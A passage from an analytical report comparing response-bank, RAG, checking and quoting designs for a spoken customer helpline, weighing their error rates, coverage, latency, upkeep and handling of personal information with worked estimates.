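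Some of this drop is arithmetic, since a model with an independent 97% chance of being right on each of four attempts gets all four right only 88.5% of the time. The rates don't transfer to a helpline, because Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. Images also accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and a telephone system doesn't have to interpret them.

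The distinction between repeated tries and variants is more useful here than the percentages. If two callers use exactly the same words, a live model may give one the right deadline and the other the wrong one. A fixed matcher working from the same transcript selects the same stored reply both times. But callers rarely use the same words, and in the banking study a change of phrasing could make the system select the wrong reply.

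More reasoning time improved the models' answers far more on text than on images. This favours preparing replies in advance, because a model can reason for several minutes about a stored reply but not while a caller waits.

### The methods side by side

The table compares these designs for a spoken helpline. The delay for fast checking is the estimate above, which assumes a model that writes 100 tokens a second.

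| Method | Main sources of error | Coverage | Delay | Upkeep | Personal or fresh information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response bank with refusal | Wrong match, false or stale entry | Prepared questions only | One search | People must review affected replies when facts change | Only through slots |
| RAG | Wrong passage, misstated or added facts | Anything the documents answer | Search and writing | Documents, index and instructions | Yes, if the system can look it up |
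| RAG with fast checking | As for RAG, minus the errors caught | Slightly less than RAG, because of false alarms | Under 0.3 s more than RAG | As for RAG, plus the checker | Yes |
| RAG with a full claim audit | As for RAG, with warnings attached | Same as RAG | Seconds more than RAG | As for RAG, plus the auditing model | Yes |
| Quoting | Wrong passage, missing qualification | Anything the documents state directly | Search and marking | Documents, index and marking model | Only if a document contains it |

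Live systems also need upkeep. LinkedIn's team found that small changes to documents, instructions or models could bring back hallucinations or outdated advice. Rebuilding a contaminated search index took hours, so the team added a way to redirect questions to a safe set of documents, which cut recovery to minutes. Still, updating a RAG system after one rule changes takes only one new document, whereas the same change may mean reviewing dozens of replies in a pre-generated bank.

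Better models reduce the benefit of a response bank, because the bank can prevent only errors that live generation would have made. If live generation is wrong on 1% of the questions the bank covers, and the bank answers 40% of turns, even a flawless bank prevents only four errors in 1,000 turns. Stronger models also help developers write, vet and match stored replies, but at these rates the bank still can't prevent more than four errors.

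A rough calculation shows how accurate matching would have to be. If an estimated 3% of two-claim replies contain an unsupported claim, all such claims are false, and a fast checker catches half of them, live generation is wrong 1.5% of the time. A bank of prepared replies, 1% of them false, would do as well only if no more than about 0.5% of its hits were wrong matches. In the banking study, the best configuration had 4.9%. The figures come from different subjects and the test questions were deliberately confusing, so a real bank of replies might do much better, but this would need to be tested on its own calls.

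Fixed replies also lack personal and current information, and a template can supply it only if someone anticipated the question. If a customer asks whether Friday's payment will overdraw the account, a live model can look up the balance and the payment, subtract the payment from the balance, and explain the result in simpler words if the customer doesn't follow. The model may get the subtraction or the explanation wrong, but a system with only fixed replies would have to pass the customer to a person.
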